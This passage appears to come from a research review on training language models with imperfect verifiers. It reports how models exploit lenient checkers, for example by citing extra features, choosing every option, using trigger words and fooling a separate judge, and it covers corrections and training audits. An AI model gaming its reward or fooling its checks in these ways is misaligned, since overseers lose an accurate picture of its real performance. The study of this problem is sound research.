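| Ignores irrelevant features (recall only) | 13% | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 50% | 0.71 |

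The verifier that checked only for sufficiency couldn't penalise extra features, so the model learned to cite more of them, from five or six to about eight. In the first run, the verifier's score ended at 0.94 while the true score was 0.67. The same mistake is easy to make with multiple-choice questions that have several right options. If the program checks only that the response includes all the right ones, a model can get full marks by choosing every option.

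The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. Almost every response had the right decision from the start, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing.

Despite the paper's title, random misreading did about as much damage as leniency. But the noisy verifier gave low rewards, while the lenient ones gave nearly perfect rewards, so someone watching only the reward would probably investigate the misreading and miss the leniency.

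Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact training:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u.$$

Here $s$ is the chance of preferring the worse explanation, $u$ is the share of steps with any learning signal, and $\beta$ is 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the decision-only verifier, the formula gives a loss of $1.81 \times 0.5 \times 13/150$, or 0.08, about half the actual loss of 0.16. The formula was fitted after the runs, and its constants did not hold in a second implementation. The sufficiency verifier again did worse than exact training in all ten repeat runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22, so its tendency to mislead is better established than the size of the loss.

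### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

In the most reassuring study, described by Gupta and Joshi, developers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. This fits the theory, because $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$ leave a fifth of the signal, which is weak but still favors correct answers. Reversing the rewards for half the questions leaves no signal, and the model failed to learn in that case. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within two points of the run without errors.

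These results are consistent with the collapse to 0.6% in the arithmetic experiment, because the model can't exploit random reversals but can reliably earn rewards with a trigger word. When Egashira and colleagues made the programming word work only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it.

However, the type of error doesn't explain everything. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although by the formula it still had 40% of the signal. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing 15% of whole groups did. In another study, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, a weaker signal can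 lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning.

Wrong reference answers are a third case, since the model can't cause them but they aren't random either. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced references with the model's own wrong answers, which rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% of references replaced to 9.8 points with all replaced.

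The choice of model and benchmark may also make noise look less harmful than it is. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The formula predicts no gain from random rewards. The model may have improved because it had already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. The run with half the questions reversed is some evidence that the reward mattered in the 40% experiment, but I expect other model families to tolerate less noise.

 

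### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows $t$ and $f$ can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward $r$ and train on the result:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. On average, a right answer gets $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29$, or 1, and a wrong one gets zero, the same as with a perfect verifier.

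GRPO would cancel this correction because it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant shift or scaling. Published methods therefore apply the correction after this normalization. Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which can restore lost training speed but can't separate right answers from wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

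Another version needs only the false-rejection rate, which it estimates during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rule's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors were introduced deliberately by rejecting answers in certain formats, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed when the reference answers were taken from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

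Nobody has tested whether these corrections work against errors the model can learn to trigger, and there is good reason to doubt it. If $f$ rises from 0.2 to 0.9 during training, the verdicts no longer show whether an answer is correct, but a correction based on the old rates still multiplies the signal by 1.4.

### Rule first, model second

In training, a cascade that checks answers with a rule and then a model rewards correct answers that the rule alone would miss. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training with the cascade improved results by 2.3 points over the rule alone but took 25.7% longer. The gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rule missed more correct answers. Xu and colleagues gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with TinyV.

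However, the rule does not protect against exploitation. It rejects gibberish, but the gibberish then goes to the model. The collapse after iteration 450 happened in this arrangement.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) limits the second model's influence. The rule puts accepted answers in an upper group and rejected ones in a lower group, and a reward model ranks answers only within each group. For instance, rejected answers might get rewards from −0.1 to 0.1 and accepted ones from 0.9 to 1.1, so a persuasive rejected answer can't score higher than an accepted one. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 66.3% with this method, compared with 57.1% with the rule alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. A language model marked these test answers, so some of the gain could come from that model and the reward model favouring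 the same kinds of answers.

When the rule rejects every answer to a question, the reward model alone determines the ranking. If the trainer then divides the rewards by their standard deviation, a small difference between two wrong answers produces as large an advantage as a big difference would. The risk may be manageable, because one study described by Gupta and Joshi used a step-scoring model only in such cases and avoided the exploitation seen when that model supplied the whole reward.

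### Audits during training

Trusted labels supply information that the training record lacks. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier at every tenth step was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step, which saves little if the exact verifier is expensive.

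In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned nothing from it, but they continued to learn arithmetic from the exact verifier. A model trained this way could still have odd habits that don't show up in its accuracy.

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training updates themselves. Their method uses correctness labels for some accepted answers to add a correction that makes wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely. They prove that it works at the current stage of training if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards errors. In a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell, the method reversed the trend.

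A simpler use of audits is to decide when to stop training. Suppose a person checks 100 recently accepted answers every 50 steps. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, the sample will usually contain between 1 and 9 errors, and if 20% are wrong, between 12 and 28. The next audit would therefore show a rise from 5% to 20%. The sample has to come from the model's latest answers, because older ones don't reflect what it has just learned.

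The auditor should also be independent of the training reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained on reasoning judges' verdicts learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to check them. For discrete answers, a hand-checked answer key avoids most of this risk.

### Better grading, small training gains

*xVerify* (2025), which introduced the verifiers of that name, reports that the 3-billion-parameter version reached 97.3% accuracy on the paper's own test set, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

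Part of the 31-point gap comes from question types that Math-Verify was not built for. On the mathematics questions in that test set, Math-Verify scored 86.7% and the other verifier scored 96.2%. If half of the answers to those questions were right, $t-f$ would be 0.73 for Math-Verify and 0.92 for the other verifier, so training with Math-Verify would have about four fifths as much signal. If the errors are mostly harmless rejections, a long enough training run can make up much of that difference, and a gain of 0.8 points would then be unsurprising.

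Measuring accuracy offline helps rule out bad verifiers. In tests by Yan and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Among accurate verifiers, the kind of errors they make matters more than their accuracy score.
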